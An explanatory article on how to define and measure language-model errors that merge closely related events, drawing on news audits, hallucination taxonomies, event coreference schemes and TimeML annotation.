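# Measuring factual errors that come from conflating closely related events

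## What an event conflation error is

An event conflation error is a false statement in which a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, treats two distinct but related events as one. For example, the model might give the date a company announced a product as the date the product went on sale, or report that a country ratified a treaty it had only signed. Researchers call false statements by language models hallucinations and have built many tests to count them.

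Event conflation errors are hard to measure because much of the false statement is correct. The company or treaty exists, and something did happen on the date given, but it was a different event from the one the statement describes.

### Two real cases

The Kyoto Protocol is a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions that governments agreed in 1997. The United States signed it in November 1998 but never ratified it. Signing a treaty shows that a government supports it and may later join. Only ratification would have bound the United States to its emission target. A president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and Bill Clinton never submitted this one to the Senate. So "The United States ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 1998" is false, even though the country, the treaty and the year are all correct for the signing.

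Apple announced its Vision Pro headset in June 2023 and began selling it in February 2024. "The Vision Pro went on sale in June 2023" is false in a slightly different way, because both events happened and the sentence only gives the announcement date as the sale date. A checker can catch this by looking up the sale date. In the Kyoto example, there is no ratification date to look up, so the checker has to establish that ratification never happened, which is usually harder.

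An event mention is a word or phrase that refers to an event, such as "signed" or "the launch". The event's arguments are its participants, time and place. For the Kyoto signing, these are the United States, the treaty, November 1998 and New York. An atomic claim is a short statement containing one piece of information, which a checker extracts from a longer answer to test separately. The reference source is whatever the checker compares the claim with. For Kyoto, a good source is the United Nations' treaty record, which lists signatures and ratifications in separate columns.

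People use "launch" for both the June presentation and the February sales, so "Apple launched the Vision Pro in June 2023" is true only if it refers to the presentation. Some events also overlap, such as a tournament and its final, which makes it harder to tell a loose description from an error.

Both cases so far are stage confusions, in which the model mistakes one step of a process for another. Treaties pass through adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force, and products through announcement, pre-order and sale. In an instance confusion, the model mistakes one event for another of the same kind, such as the 2017 British general election for the one in 2019. The participants are right but the verb is wrong in a stage confusion, whereas an instance confusion has the right verb ("won the election") but the wrong date, and perhaps the wrong winner too. In both kinds, the counterpart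 event is the one that the model mixes in.

### One sentence, several possible causes

Many false statements about events involve no conflation. If a chatbot dates the first Vision Pro sales to August 2022, the date is wrong, but not through conflation, because no step of the product's release happened then. If it describes a national referendum on the Kyoto Protocol, it has invented an event. A model whose training text ends in autumn 2023 may answer today that Apple has announced the headset but does not sell it yet, which is outdated information that was true in autumn 2023.

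These distinctions concern where a sentence came from, though, and a reader sees only the sentence. The earlier example, "Apple began selling the Vision Pro in June 2023", could have several causes. The model may treat the announcement and the start of sales as one event. It may have no information about the sale and guess June by chance. If its training text stops in July 2023, it has only one date to attach to the headset and may make up a sale to go with it. Or it may be repeating a website's mistake.

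Chatbots that search the web can also conflate events by retrieving the wrong article. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News reports to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. One question was which city would host the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. A chatbot that found an article about the first round could name the wrong city while reporting that article accurately. The answer would look like a typical instance confusion, but the error would have occurred in the search step. Whether it should count as a conflation error depends on whether one is testing the language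 model or the whole product, including its search engine.

The user's question can also contain the conflation. Suzgun and colleagues altered some questions to include a subtle false premise, like one a user might introduce when half-remembering a story. Chatbots that had answered 88–96% of well-formed questions correctly got only 19–70% of the altered ones right, and the most vulnerable accepted the made-up fact 64% of the time. The false premises were of many kinds, so these figures do not measure the rate of event conflation. But somebody who asks how the Vision Pro sold in the summer of 2023 has already merged its announcement with its release, and an answer that accepts the premise will repeat the error.

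A wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the right one. *HACK* (2025) is about hallucinations in which the answer does not match the model's internal knowledge. In such a case, a model could hold both Vision Pro dates and still produce the wrong one. A false answer that matches the counterpart event is therefore some evidence of conflation, and fairly good evidence if it keeps recurring, but distinguishing conflation from missing knowledge requires a test designed for that purpose.

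### Public cases and news audits

In January 2025 the BBC reported that an Apple feature that used AI to summarise phone notifications had shown users an alert saying Luke Littler had won the PDC World Darts Championship. Littler had won his semi-final but had not yet played the final. This looks like stage confusion, in which a step towards an outcome is reported as the outcome itself. The alert was false when people read it, but Littler went on to win the final, so anyone who graded it a week later against a list of champions would have marked it correct. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps later that month.

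A probable instance confusion appears in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Microsoft's Copilot who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 election, although Portugal had voted again in May 2025, a month before the question. The audit discusses this answer alongside outdated ones, such as several that still named Francis as pope after his death. Copilot may have relied on outdated information or confused the two elections, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

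Conflation can also occur across a whole account even when each sentence is correct on its own. In the same audit, the Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants "often combine information from articles published at different times", which creates a misleading story. Yle considered this problem worst for events that are still unfolding.

The audits do not count conflation errors separately. The journalists rated each answer on broad criteria (accuracy, sourcing, opinion versus fact, editorialization and context) as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. Of 2,709 answers to the core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue and 20% had a significant issue with accuracy. That 20% includes answers that misquote a minister and answers that misplace an election, and the ratings do not separate the two.

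The companion document, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), comes closer. It sorts the journalists' examples into named failure modes. Under "inaccurate representation of chronology" it lists "conflating chronologically separate editions/versions of the same event", illustrated by the British elections of 2017 and 2019, which nearly matches the definition of instance confusion. Fabricated facts and out-of-date information have their own entries, so the scheme distinguishes them from instance confusion, at least on paper. But it has no entry for stage confusion, and the chronology heading also covers events in the wrong order and past events described as future. Both of the real answers given under that heading are of the last kind. One treated Donald Trump's re-election as hypothetical after it had happened, and the other, from June 2025, said two astronauts were still expected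 home in February.

Some likely conflations are listed in the *Toolkit* under categories other than chronology. ChatGPT wrote that Trump's "tariff escalation" had caused a stock market crash in April 2025. The Radio-Canada evaluator objected that the turmoil followed the 2 April announcement of so-called reciprocal tariffs, not the escalation between Washington and its North American partners. These are two related events in one trade dispute, but the example is listed under causal relations. That placement is defensible because the sentence makes a false causal claim, but a search for conflations in the chronology entries would miss it.

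### How published taxonomies label it

According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), most papers on hallucination measure a single error rate without distinguishing between kinds of error. Several of the papers that do sort errors have a category that sounds like it fits event conflation, but each of these categories is either broader than event conflation or about something else.

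The most promising name is "Time Wrap", which Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) defined in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* as a "mashed fusion of events from different timelines". Their example is a text in which Barack Obama, not Joe Biden, is president during the war in Ukraine. This text names the wrong officeholder but doesn't mistake one event for another. Crowd workers gave the label to about 12,000 sentences from models of that period, but the definition is so loose that the count is little help in estimating how many of them conflated two events. The Vision Pro sentence would probably not get this label anyway, because Rawte and colleagues have another category, "Numeric Nuisance", for wrong dates and other figures about past events.

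*HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025), which presents a taxonomy of eleven error types and a detector trained on it, classifies confusion between periods, individuals or events as "factual inference error", along with missing details and causes in the wrong order. Its annotation rules also require the error to involve several facts. If only one atomic fact is wrong, the error is a "factual recall error". The label for the same mistake can therefore depend on how much the model writes. A bare "The United States ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 1998" would most naturally count as a recall error, while a paragraph that builds a story on the same confusion would count as an inference error.

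The detector did badly on both factual inference errors and factual recall errors. It correctly labeled only 9 of the 54 factual inference errors in the test set, and often labeled such errors as containing no hallucination. Supplying a relevant Wikipedia passage raised its F1 score (which combines the share of errors found with the share of its flags that were correct, out of 100) from 27 to 52 on factual inference errors, but only from 36 to 38 on factual recall errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that detecting errors that link several facts depends especially on outside knowledge. The result is at most a hint about event conflation, because GPT-4o generated these errors on request and nobody reported how many concerned events.

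*Face4RAG* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. Its taxonomy is one that includes a "conflation error", defined as an answer that wrongly combines entities from the document. The example given involves no events. The document explains that inorganic chemicals in sunscreen reflect light and organic ones absorb ultraviolet rays, and the answer attributes both effects to both kinds. The taxonomy puts swapped events under "entity inversion", and its example of that error is much closer to stage confusion. A silkworm takes 25 to 32 days from hatching to cocoon and then spends 15 to 18 days as a pupa, and the false text swaps the two durations.

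The choice between those two labels changes how good current checkers appear to be at finding event mix-ups, although neither category is really about them. All seven checking methods that Xu, Cai and colleagues compared on synthetic Chinese answers caught fewer conflation errors than inversions. The best method caught 76% of conflation errors and 99% of inversions, while one called FELM caught 22% and 92%.

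The definition that fits best comes from legal scholarship. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a paper on regulation, lists "conflation of facts", in which a model blends facts from different contexts, events or sources so that they seem to form one story. This category includes event conflation, but it also includes other errors, such as combining details from two conflicting reports of one event. Most rows of the paper's table give an example or a fairly specific description of the behaviour, but the entry for conflation of facts is general, and the paper does not measure how often it occurs.

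Other schemes classify errors by time. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) counts inaccurate chronological connections as "relation-error" and treats outdated statements as a separate type. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, groups outdated, anachronistic and otherwise mistimed facts as "temporal disorientation". The example given is the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016. He has never won it, so the example is an invented event rather than a mistimed one.

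None of these taxonomies has a separate label for event conflation. The closest is a single bullet in the broadcasters' toolkit. One practical problem with grouping conflation with other errors is that it may need a different remedy. Letting a model search for recent news is an obvious remedy for outdated knowledge, but if the model has merged an announcement with a launch, the search may well return the announcement and leave the error uncorrected.

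The other loss occurs when people build tests from their categories. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted the mistakes in 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had printed between 2020 and 2023. One article had stated that someone "proposed a budget to Congress" when the proposal was only expected. This is a clear stage confusion, but it was classed as "Other", along with eight other word errors. Wrong dates had their own category, with 24 cases. Iwamoto and colleagues then generated a synthetic test for error detectors from seven of their categories, which included dates but not "Other". To make a false year, the procedure picks a random one within five years of the correct year. That year will match a counterpart event only by chance, so a detector can score well on the date items without having to detect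 a conflation.

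## When two descriptions refer to the same event

A test for conflation must pair each event with a closely related one, and someone must first decide that the two are different events. This is easy for the signing and ratification of a treaty. It is harder for a bombing and its explosion, or for a visit a government announces and the visit that then takes place. If the answer key treats such a pair as one event, mixing them up does not count as an error.

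Researchers who label news articles have had to decide when two descriptions refer to the same event since the 1990s, because they want software to collect everything that different reports say about one event. They call this relation between descriptions "event coreference", and they give annotators written rules for recognising it. Several of these rules conflict with each other. None was written for grading chatbots, so what each would mean for a conflation test must be inferred from how it works on news text.

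Philosophers have asked the same question more generally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* describes Jaegwon Kim's answer, that an event is an object's having a property at a time. The event of x having property P at time t is the same as the event of y having property Q at time t′ if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′. This criterion correctly separates a country's signing of the Kyoto Protocol from its ratification. The country is the same but the properties differ, so these are two events that can be confused.

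Kim's condition also splits events that most people would count as one. Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him, but Kim has to count two events because being a stabbing and being a killing are different properties. A grader who applied Kim's condition strictly would have to mark a merge whenever a model treated the stabbing as the killing, though hardly any reader would see a factual error there. Donald Davidson eventually preferred to identify events by their place and time, which causes the opposite problem. If a metal ball warms up while it rotates, the warming and the rotation count as a single event.

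### Matching time, place and participants

The strict rules in annotation projects resemble Kim's condition, with all the participants in place of the single object. ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) was a programme for testing software that extracts facts from text, and Light ERE (for "entities, relations and events") was a simplified successor. *From Light to Rich ERE* (Song, Bies and colleagues, 2015) explains that coreference meant strict identity in both. Light ERE annotators linked two mentions only if they had the same agents, patients (whoever or whatever the action affects), time and location. *Identity and Granularity of Events in Text* (Vossen and Cybulska, 2017) gives nearly the same rule for ECB+, a widely used collection of news articles with coreference labels. Under this rule, John giving Mary the book on Tuesday and John giving Mary the book on Wednesday are two events.

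A rule like this distinguishes the two events in most conflation errors. The British elections of 2017 and 2019 have different dates, and so do the Vision Pro's announcement and the start of its sales. But a sentence seldom gives all the details. In one of Vossen and Cybulska's examples, an article reports that an actress has entered a clinic called Promises, and the next sentence says she was heading to a treatment facility in Malibu on Tuesday. Only the second sentence gives a date. Their software therefore gathers details from the whole article before it compares events across articles. It rejects a match if only one event has a date, but accepts it if neither does.

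The software can compare dates by year, month or day, so somebody also has to choose how exact the match should be. Comparing years would keep the Vision Pro's two events apart, but would not separate a product's announcement in March from its release that September. On ECB+, months worked no better than years, because the year was already enough to tell its similar events apart. Vossen and Cybulska warn that loose settings lump events together, while very strict ones make every mention a separate event. They add that people have no clear-cut intuitions about how to break an event into smaller ones.

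Other projects made the rule stricter in different ways. For NewsReader, a European project that reconstructed storylines from news, *Annotated Data, version 1* (Cybulska, van Erp and colleagues, 2014) required that an annotator could swap one mention for the other without changing the meaning. *EventFull* (2024) has annotators order the events first, then lets them link only mentions they have judged to happen at the same time.

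A visit planned for 23 April and a visit that took place on 23 April can have the same participants, place and time, so matching these details does not settle whether to treat them as the same event. Light ERE's annotators did not face this problem because they marked only events that a text presented as having happened.

### Event hoppers

Song and colleagues dropped the strict rule when they expanded Light ERE into a fuller scheme, Rich ERE. Annotators kept meeting mentions that they felt were the same event but that failed the test, and some marked them inconsistently as a result. The replacement is the event hopper, a container for all the mentions that "feel" coreferential to the annotator. Mentions can share a hopper under five criteria:

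- They have the same event type and subtype, from a fixed list that includes attacks, meetings and elections.
- They have the same general scope in time and place, though not necessarily the same date. "Attack in Baghdad on Thursday" can join "bombing in the Green Zone last week".
- The words may describe the event at different levels of detail, such as "assaulting 32 people" and "wielded a knife".
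- The participants and other arguments may conflict, as in "18 killed" and "dozens killed".
- Their realis labels may differ.

Realis is the label for how a text presents an event. In Rich ERE, it can be Actual, Generic or Other. The event in "He emailed her" is Actual. Drug smugglers' habitual use of a route through Turkey is Generic. An event scheduled for the future, such as Saudi Arabia starting to build a tower next week, is Other, as are hypothetical, uncertain and negated events.

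The fifth criterion matters most for conflation. In *Cross-Document, Cross-Language Event Coreference Annotation Using Event Hoppers*, Song, Bies and colleagues extended the rule to mentions in different articles. One of their examples pairs a White House statement that Barack Obama "will visit" London the next month with another article's report that he had "arrived" at the Globe Theatre in London on 23 April 2016. Annotators should judge the two mentions coreferential, even though the first is labeled Other and the second Actual.

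Suppose a chatbot reads only the White House statement and writes that Obama has visited London. This is a stage confusion, but a metric built on hoppers would count the two mentions as one event, so it would penalise a system for separating them rather than for merging them.

The 2015 event tasks of TAC KBP, an evaluation series from the US standards agency NIST, grouped events by the hopper rule, according to *A Comparison of Event Representations in DEFT* by Bies, Song and colleagues. The difference between plan and fact remains in the data, because Rich ERE annotators give every mention its own realis label. In the 2014 event argument task, pairs of human assessors chose the same realis label 87% of the time. An evaluator could therefore require a system to get both the grouping and the label right, but a grouping score alone does not reflect the label.

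The rule makes sense for its original purpose. Someone building a database of world events wants one record for Obama's trip that includes information from both the announcement and the arrival. News reports of the same event may also differ, for example on the number of perpetrators in an attack, especially in the first hours. In another example, one text states that John Smith was killed in Canada and another that many people believe the man "was actually shot dead in Iowa". The annotators link these because both concern the same death.

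A truthfulness test needs some of this tolerance for mismatched details. If every detail had to match before a sentence could refer to an event, a sentence with a wrong date would not be about that event. "The Vision Pro went on sale in August 2022" is a false statement about the real start of sales, and a grader can call it false only after recognising which event it is about. However, a conflation test cannot apply the same tolerance to realis.

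Elsewhere, the rule is fairly strict about linking mentions. Annotators treat Angela Merkel's election wins in 2005, 2009 and 2013 as three events. The sentence "Merkel's re-election was never in doubt" could refer to 2009 or 2013, and if the surrounding text doesn't settle which, they leave the mention unlinked. This default would help with instance confusions, because a grader could not assume that a vague sentence was about whichever year made it true.

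The list of event types also gives some protection against stage confusion. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Rich ERE Annotation Guidelines Overview* (2016) has 38 subtypes, with separate entries for winning an election and starting in a position. A product announcement would most naturally fall under "broadcast" and a shipment under the movement of an artifact, so the two could not share a hopper. But "Apple will ship the headset next year" and "Apple shipped the headset" could share one, for the same reason as in the example of Obama's visit. The scheme does not cover the Kyoto example because it has no subtype for signing or ratifying a treaty.

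Annotators also had trouble telling part of an event from the whole. Song and colleagues tell them to put a wave of protests and one of its marches in separate hoppers, but concede that a part of an event is sometimes hard to distinguish from the same event told in more detail. Annotators judged 55,009 pairs and linked 892 of them (1.6%), but the project lacked the money to have two people judge the same pairs, so it is unknown how consistently people apply the hopper rule across articles.

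*Richer Event Description* (O'Gorman, Wright-Bettner and Palmer, 2016), a corpus of 95 news and forum texts, takes the opposite approach. It allows identity only between mentions with the same polarity (affirmed or negated) and the same modality, its counterpart to realis. A possible visit and an actual one would therefore not be marked as the same event, though mentions that differ in modality can get a looser "bridging" link.

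A ban on mixing modalities might not separate a mention of a firm plan from a mention of the event as having happened. In a comparison by Bies and colleagues, one sentence states that Jean-Rene Fourtou "will replace" Barry Diller as a chief executive. Rich ERE labels the replacement Other. *Richer Event Description* labels it Actual and separately records that it should happen after the article's date. If "Obama will visit London" were labeled the same way, it would have the same modality as "arrived", and the ban would not keep the two mentions apart.

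People also rarely agreed on where the looser links belong. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, O'Gorman and colleagues' annotators scored 65.5 for event coreference, 25.1 for links between a set of events and a subset, and 5.8 for bridging. Bridging covers other relations besides the one between a plan and its fulfilment, so the 5.8 does not measure how well people tell those two apart. Still, the low score suggests that an evaluator should not count on annotators to mark that relation unprompted.

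### Partial identity

Under all these rules, annotators answer yes or no on whether two descriptions refer to the same event. Hovy, Mitamura and colleagues (2013), in *Events are Not Simple*, argue that many pairs need an answer in between. They open with a sentence about an academic conference that was in Montreal last year, followed by "this year we did it in Atlanta". The "it" cannot refer to the Montreal conference, but it doesn't refer to an unrelated event either.

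Hovy and colleagues distinguish three degrees of identity between event mentions. Two mentions are fully identical if they do not differ in meaning, which requires their agents, location and time to be the same or compatible. They are quasi-identical if they share a core but one carries information that the other lacks. Otherwise they do not corefer. Hovy and colleagues take mentions to refer to events as the text presents them, and treat whether those events happened as a separate question. That is reasonable for studying how texts cohere, but even a perfect coreference label does not show whether an event happened.

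Quasi-identity has two main types. In membership, one mention refers to a set of similar events and the other to one or more of them, as with "three parties" and "the first one". The events in the set differ in time, place or some of their participants. In the subevent relation, one mention refers to a whole sequence of actions, such as a restaurant meal, and the other to a step in it, such as paying the waiter. The step happens within the time and place of the whole sequence, with largely the same participants.

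People often name a whole sequence of events after its key step. In "he planned the explosion", the explosion can include the planning, the planting of the bomb and the detonation. Hovy and colleagues call this the wide reading, and the detonation alone the narrow reading. Likewise, in "James perpetrated the shooting. He was arrested for the attack", "shooting" means the whole attack, but it would mean a single act if the second sentence were about who pulled the trigger. Two uses of the same word never corefer if one has the wide reading and the other the narrow.

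The Vision Pro's "launch" is similarly ambiguous because it can cover everything from the presentation to the first sales. A grader who doesn't first decide what "launch" covers may grade the same sentence inconsistently.

Most stage confusions, however, are not cases of quasi-identity. Signing and ratifying are both steps in joining a treaty, and each could be a subevent of that process, but neither is part of the other. Similarly, for instance confusions, the 2017 and 2019 British elections are both members of the series of British elections, but neither is a member of the other. Hovy and colleagues define no relation between two steps of one process or two members of one series, so these pairs do not corefer, which is the result a conflation test needs.

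They find it hard to decide whether "she was elected President" and "she took office as President" refer to the same event. They ask whether being elected automatically entails taking office, note that in some political systems it may, and treat such doubtful cases as quasi-identical. Entailment seems the wrong test for checking facts, because the two events have different dates even where every winner takes office. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024 and took office in January 2025, so "Trump took office in November 2024" is false. A metric that gave partial credit for quasi-identity would count this claim as partly correct.

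An evaluator also cannot treat all quasi-identical pairs as distinct events. "She sold the book" and "she sold Peter the book" are quasi-identical because the second adds the buyer, but both may describe the same sale. If so, a model that treats them as one event has not confused two different events.

To see whether annotators could apply the scheme, Hovy and colleagues had three to six people label each of 100 articles about bombings, wars and other violence. They refined the guidelines on the first third and measured agreement on the remaining 65 articles with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.620 for full coreference, 0.467 for subevents and 0.213 for membership. Hovy and colleagues consider the membership score unreliable because it rests on few cases. The articles averaged 2.7 membership links each, compared with 7.2 subevent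 links and 19.5 full coreference links.

The subevent result is the more informative of the two low scores because it shows that trained people with detailed guidelines still disagreed a good deal about which events were part of which others, even in a field where the usual sequence of steps is fairly clear. It doesn't show that they would disagree about signing and ratification, since the texts and the question were of a different kind.

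### Partial identity across articles

Pratapa, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-document Event Identity via Dense Annotation*, looked at the same problem in a larger and less controlled setting. Their dataset, CDEC-WN, contains 176 Wikinews articles about disasters and accidents, covering 55 developing stories. They made 198 pairs of articles on the same story and gave each pair to three crowd workers, who compared every event mention in one article with every mention in the other. For each pair of mentions they linked, the workers also said whether the two overlapped in place, in time and in participants, and whether one event included the other.

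Pratapa and colleagues did not ask workers to label links as partial, but inferred it when a majority of the follow-up answers indicated inclusion or only an overlap in the details. Of 4,282 links, 2,914 were classified as full and 1,368, or about 32%, as partial. Nearly a third of the links that a yes-or-no scheme would record as "same event" may therefore join events that are only partly the same.

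Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 over all the pairs of mentions. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. All three workers had marked 31% of the full links but only 13% of the partial ones. Some of the disagreement was oversight, because a worker who missed a link counts as disagreeing with it. Pratapa and colleagues found many valid links that only one worker had made, and one of them went through the single-worker links to decide which to keep.

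The instructions may also explain some of the gap. They showed workers only full matches and clear non-matches. One non-match was "bombing" and "explosion", on the grounds that the explosion is a smaller event within the bombing. Yet the paper's examples of partial coreference include the Boston Marathon "bombing" and its "explosions". A worker who followed the instructions would have left out links that are marked correct in the finished dataset.

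The instructions agree with the hopper rule on plans. In one example, a couple had been planning to "go" to Paris and finally "went" there last month, and workers learned to mark "go" and "went" as the same event. A system that did well on CDEC-WN could therefore still tend to mistake plans for facts.

Pratapa and colleagues recognised membership and subevents as partial links, and added a third type that they call spatiotemporal continuity, in which an event keeps its identity while changing gradually as it moves through space and time. One article describes Richard as a tropical storm with winds of 70 mph over Honduras, and another as a hurricane with winds of 90 mph making landfall in Belize. A cholera outbreak in Haiti remains one outbreak while its death toll rises from about 200 to 292. For events like these, it is hard to tell a stage confusion from a loose description. "Hurricane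 Richard lashed Honduras" calls the storm a hurricane before it had become one, but many readers would take "Hurricane Richard" simply as its name.

Partial identity also doesn't fit the usual way of storing coreference, which puts all mentions of an event in one group. Grouping assumes that identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. For example, one sentence might mention a 7.1-magnitude aftershock, another some smaller aftershocks, and a third 60 aftershocks over a week. The large aftershock and the smaller ones each partly corefer with the 60, but not with each other. Putting all three mentions in one group would record the large aftershock as identical to the smaller ones.

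The same chain can cause a stage confusion. If an annotator links Apple's June 2023 presentation to "the launch", and "the launch" to the first sales, then grouping the linked mentions makes the presentation and the first sales one event. Pratapa and colleagues avoided this by keeping the links as pairs instead of grouping them. Their data make it less clear how often partial identity breaks a chain. In a sample of the test set, an expert examined 173 pairs that seemed to violate transitivity and found that 149 were coreferential links the dataset had missed.

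For the benchmark, they then merged full and partial links into a single "coreference" label. They reasoned that people find the boundary hard to see and that users mainly want to know whether two mentions share any identity. Anyone who uses the dataset to study conflation would have to undo this merge, because the benchmark counts linking a bombing to one of its explosions as correct.

Some of this disagreement may be more than carelessness. Marta Recasens and colleagues, whose work on people and objects Pratapa and colleagues draw on, treated identity as a continuum with "near-identity" in the middle. They located near-identity through cases where annotators disagreed, because people are not fully aware of it and find it hard to label directly. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026), a study of coreference in general, found that all three annotators chose the same earlier expression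 for a word to refer back to in 49% of cases, and at least two did in 83%. Where language models had disagreed with one another, all three annotators agreed in only 39% of cases. These figures are not specific to events, but such disagreement makes it risky to use one person's judgement of identity as an answer key.

### Four pairs under six rules

Some pairs of descriptions refer to different events under nearly every rule, so an evaluator can count merging them as an error without first settling what an event is. For other pairs, the answer depends on the rule, so a test that includes them has to state which rule it uses. A test that includes plans and their fulfilment also needs to label realis (whether the event is presented as having actually happened), because several of the rules would otherwise treat the two as one event.

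The table compares four pairs. An asterisk marks a verdict that comes from applying the rule to a pair its authors did not discuss.

| Rule | Announcing and shipping a product | Signing and ratifying a treaty | Planned and actual visit | Bombing and explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's condition | Different* | Different* | Same, if the visit goes as planned* | Different* |
| Same time, place and participants | Different* | Different* | Same, if the details match*; Light ERE leaves out the plan | Same, if the details match* |
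| Event hopper (Song and colleagues) | Different* | No verdict, because neither is a listed event type* | Same | Unclear: levels of detail may differ, but a part should not join its whole* |
| *Richer Event Description* (O'Gorman and colleagues) | Different* | Different* | Different if the plan is uncertain; possibly the same if it is firm* | Different, linked as part and whole* |
| Full and partial identity (Hovy and colleagues) | Different* | Different* | Probably quasi-identical* | Same if both words have the wide reading; subevent if one is narrow |
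| Crowd instructions (Pratapa and colleagues) | Different* | Different* | Same | Different |

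## Marking whether an event was reported, planned, begun or completed

In November 2001 the American energy companies Enron and Dynegy announced that they would merge. Dynegy called off the deal later that month, but newspapers had already written a lot about "the merger", so a program that collects events from articles could easily record it as having happened. In *TimeML*, Pustejovsky, Castaño and colleagues gave "Did the Enron merger with Dynegy take place?" as an example of a question that the systems of the early 2000s could not handle.

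TimeML is a set of tags for marking the events and times in a text and the relations between them. Annotators use it to mark, for example, whether a company announced a shipment or began one. Coreference rules that group a plan with its fulfilment don't separate such stages, and a model that confuses them loses the same information.

### Event classes and links

Annotators tag each word that refers to an event and assign it one of seven classes, for which Saurí, Littman and colleagues (2004), in *TimeML Annotation Guidelines, Version 1.1*, list typical verbs. Four of the classes matter most for stage confusion:

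- Reporting: someone states or describes an event ("say", "report").
- Intensional action: an action introduces a second event that may not have happened ("try", "promise", "agree", "postpone").
- Aspectual: the verb picks out a phase of another event ("begin", "stop", "finish").
- Occurrence: most other things that happen ("land", "arrive").

The remaining classes cover states, perceptions such as "see", and intensional states such as "hope" and "plan". "Signed" and "ratified" would both be occurrences, so the class does not distinguish those two stages.

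In TimeML, annotators record negation and modal verbs such as "would" on event instances, and one verb can have several instances. "John taught on Monday but not on Tuesday" has one verb and two instances, and the annotator marks the second as negative.

Three types of link then connect the instances. A TLINK, or temporal link, places an event before, after or within another event or a date. It can also mark two mentions as the same event.

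A subordination link (SLINK) connects a verb to an event that depends on it, and the link's type often shows whether the dependent event happened. "John managed to leave the party" gets a factive link because it implies that he left. "John prevented the divorce" gets a counter-factive link because it implies that the divorce didn't happen. "Mary wanted John to buy some wine" gets a modal link and "John said he bought some wine" gets an evidential link, but neither link shows whether John bought any.

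An ALINK, or aspectual link, connects a verb like "begin" to the event whose phase it describes. Its five types are initiating, reinitiating, continuing, terminating and culminating. The last two should distinguish an event that merely stopped, as when someone stops talking, from one that reached its natural end, as when someone finishes assembling a table. Saurí and colleagues apply this distinction inconsistently. They list "finish" under culmination but code "John finished reading" as a termination in one of their worked examples. Annotators who copied that example would confuse completing something with giving it up.

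TimeBank is the main collection of texts with these tags. *TimeBank 1.2 Documentation* (Pustejovsky, Littman and colleagues, 2006) lists 7,935 event tags, 6,418 TLINKs, 2,932 SLINKs and 265 ALINKs in the collection's 183 news articles. With about 16 SLINKs per article, TimeBank has plenty of material on events that somebody reported or intended, but it has only about three ALINKs for every two articles.

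The 265 ALINKs are too few for a good test of whether models can tell an event's phases apart. Even if they were spread evenly over the five types, each type would have 53, and chance alone could shift a score based on 53 items by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The sample is also narrow, because an ALINK requires a verb like "begin" or "finish". A report that a company opened pre-orders and later delivered the first units describes two stages of a release without any ALINK. A test of phases would need sentences written or collected for that purpose.

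### A worked annotation

The invented sentence "In March the firm announced it would ship in June; it began shipping in August" contains four event mentions. "Announced" is a reporting event, "began" is an aspectual event, and "ship" and "shipping" are occurrences. "Began shipping" gets two tags because Saurí and colleagues treat an aspectual verb and its main verb as separate events. The annotator records the modal "would" on the instance of "ship".

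The three months are tagged as dates, with the year left open unless the article's date supplies it. Each "in" is tagged as a signal, a word that shows how an event relates to a time.

| Link | From | To | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLINK | announced | March | is included | The announcement fell within March |
| SLINK | announced | ship | evidential | The shipping is what the firm announced |
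| TLINK | ship | June | is included | The announced shipping belongs in June |
| ALINK | began | shipping | initiates | The beginning is the first phase of the shipping |
| TLINK | began | August | is included | The beginning fell within August |
| TLINK | announced | began | before | The announcement came first |

The SLINK between "announced" and "ship" does not support the inference that the firm shipped in March. March is the date of "announced", and an SLINK does not apply one event's date to the other. To draw that inference, a model has to treat the two events as one, which is a stage confusion.

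"Shipped in June" is a subtler error, because the annotation does contain a TLINK between "ship" and "June". A program that extracted only the TLINKs would put the shipping on its timeline in June. The SLINK alone does not rule out the error, since "the firm said it shipped in June" would also get an evidential SLINK. The "would" on the instance of "ship" marks the shipping as a plan.

The ALINK shows only that the shipping started in August, so it does not support "the firm completed its shipments in August". An evaluation that checked only the order of events could miss the difference between starting and completing. *TLEX* (2024), which presents a method for extracting timelines from TimeML, notes that an initiating ALINK imposes the same constraints on time as the TLINK for one event beginning another.

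The annotation does not link "ship" to "shipping", although a reader understands that the August shipping carries out the June plan late. An identity TLINK would not work, because the same event would then have to take place in June and begin in August. TimeML has no link type for fulfilling a plan, so the two are annotated as separate events with no record of how they are related.

### Separate time axes

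Annotators often disagree about the order of two events when one of them is only an intention. A news report on Kosovo stated that Serbian police had tried to eliminate a separatist army and restore order, and that at least 51 people were killed in clashes. One annotator may place restoring order before the killings because the attempt came first, while another may place it after them because order had still not returned when people died. Ning, Wu and Roth (2018), in *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, argue that pairs like this help explain why agreement in earlier datasets was usually only in the 60s out of 100.

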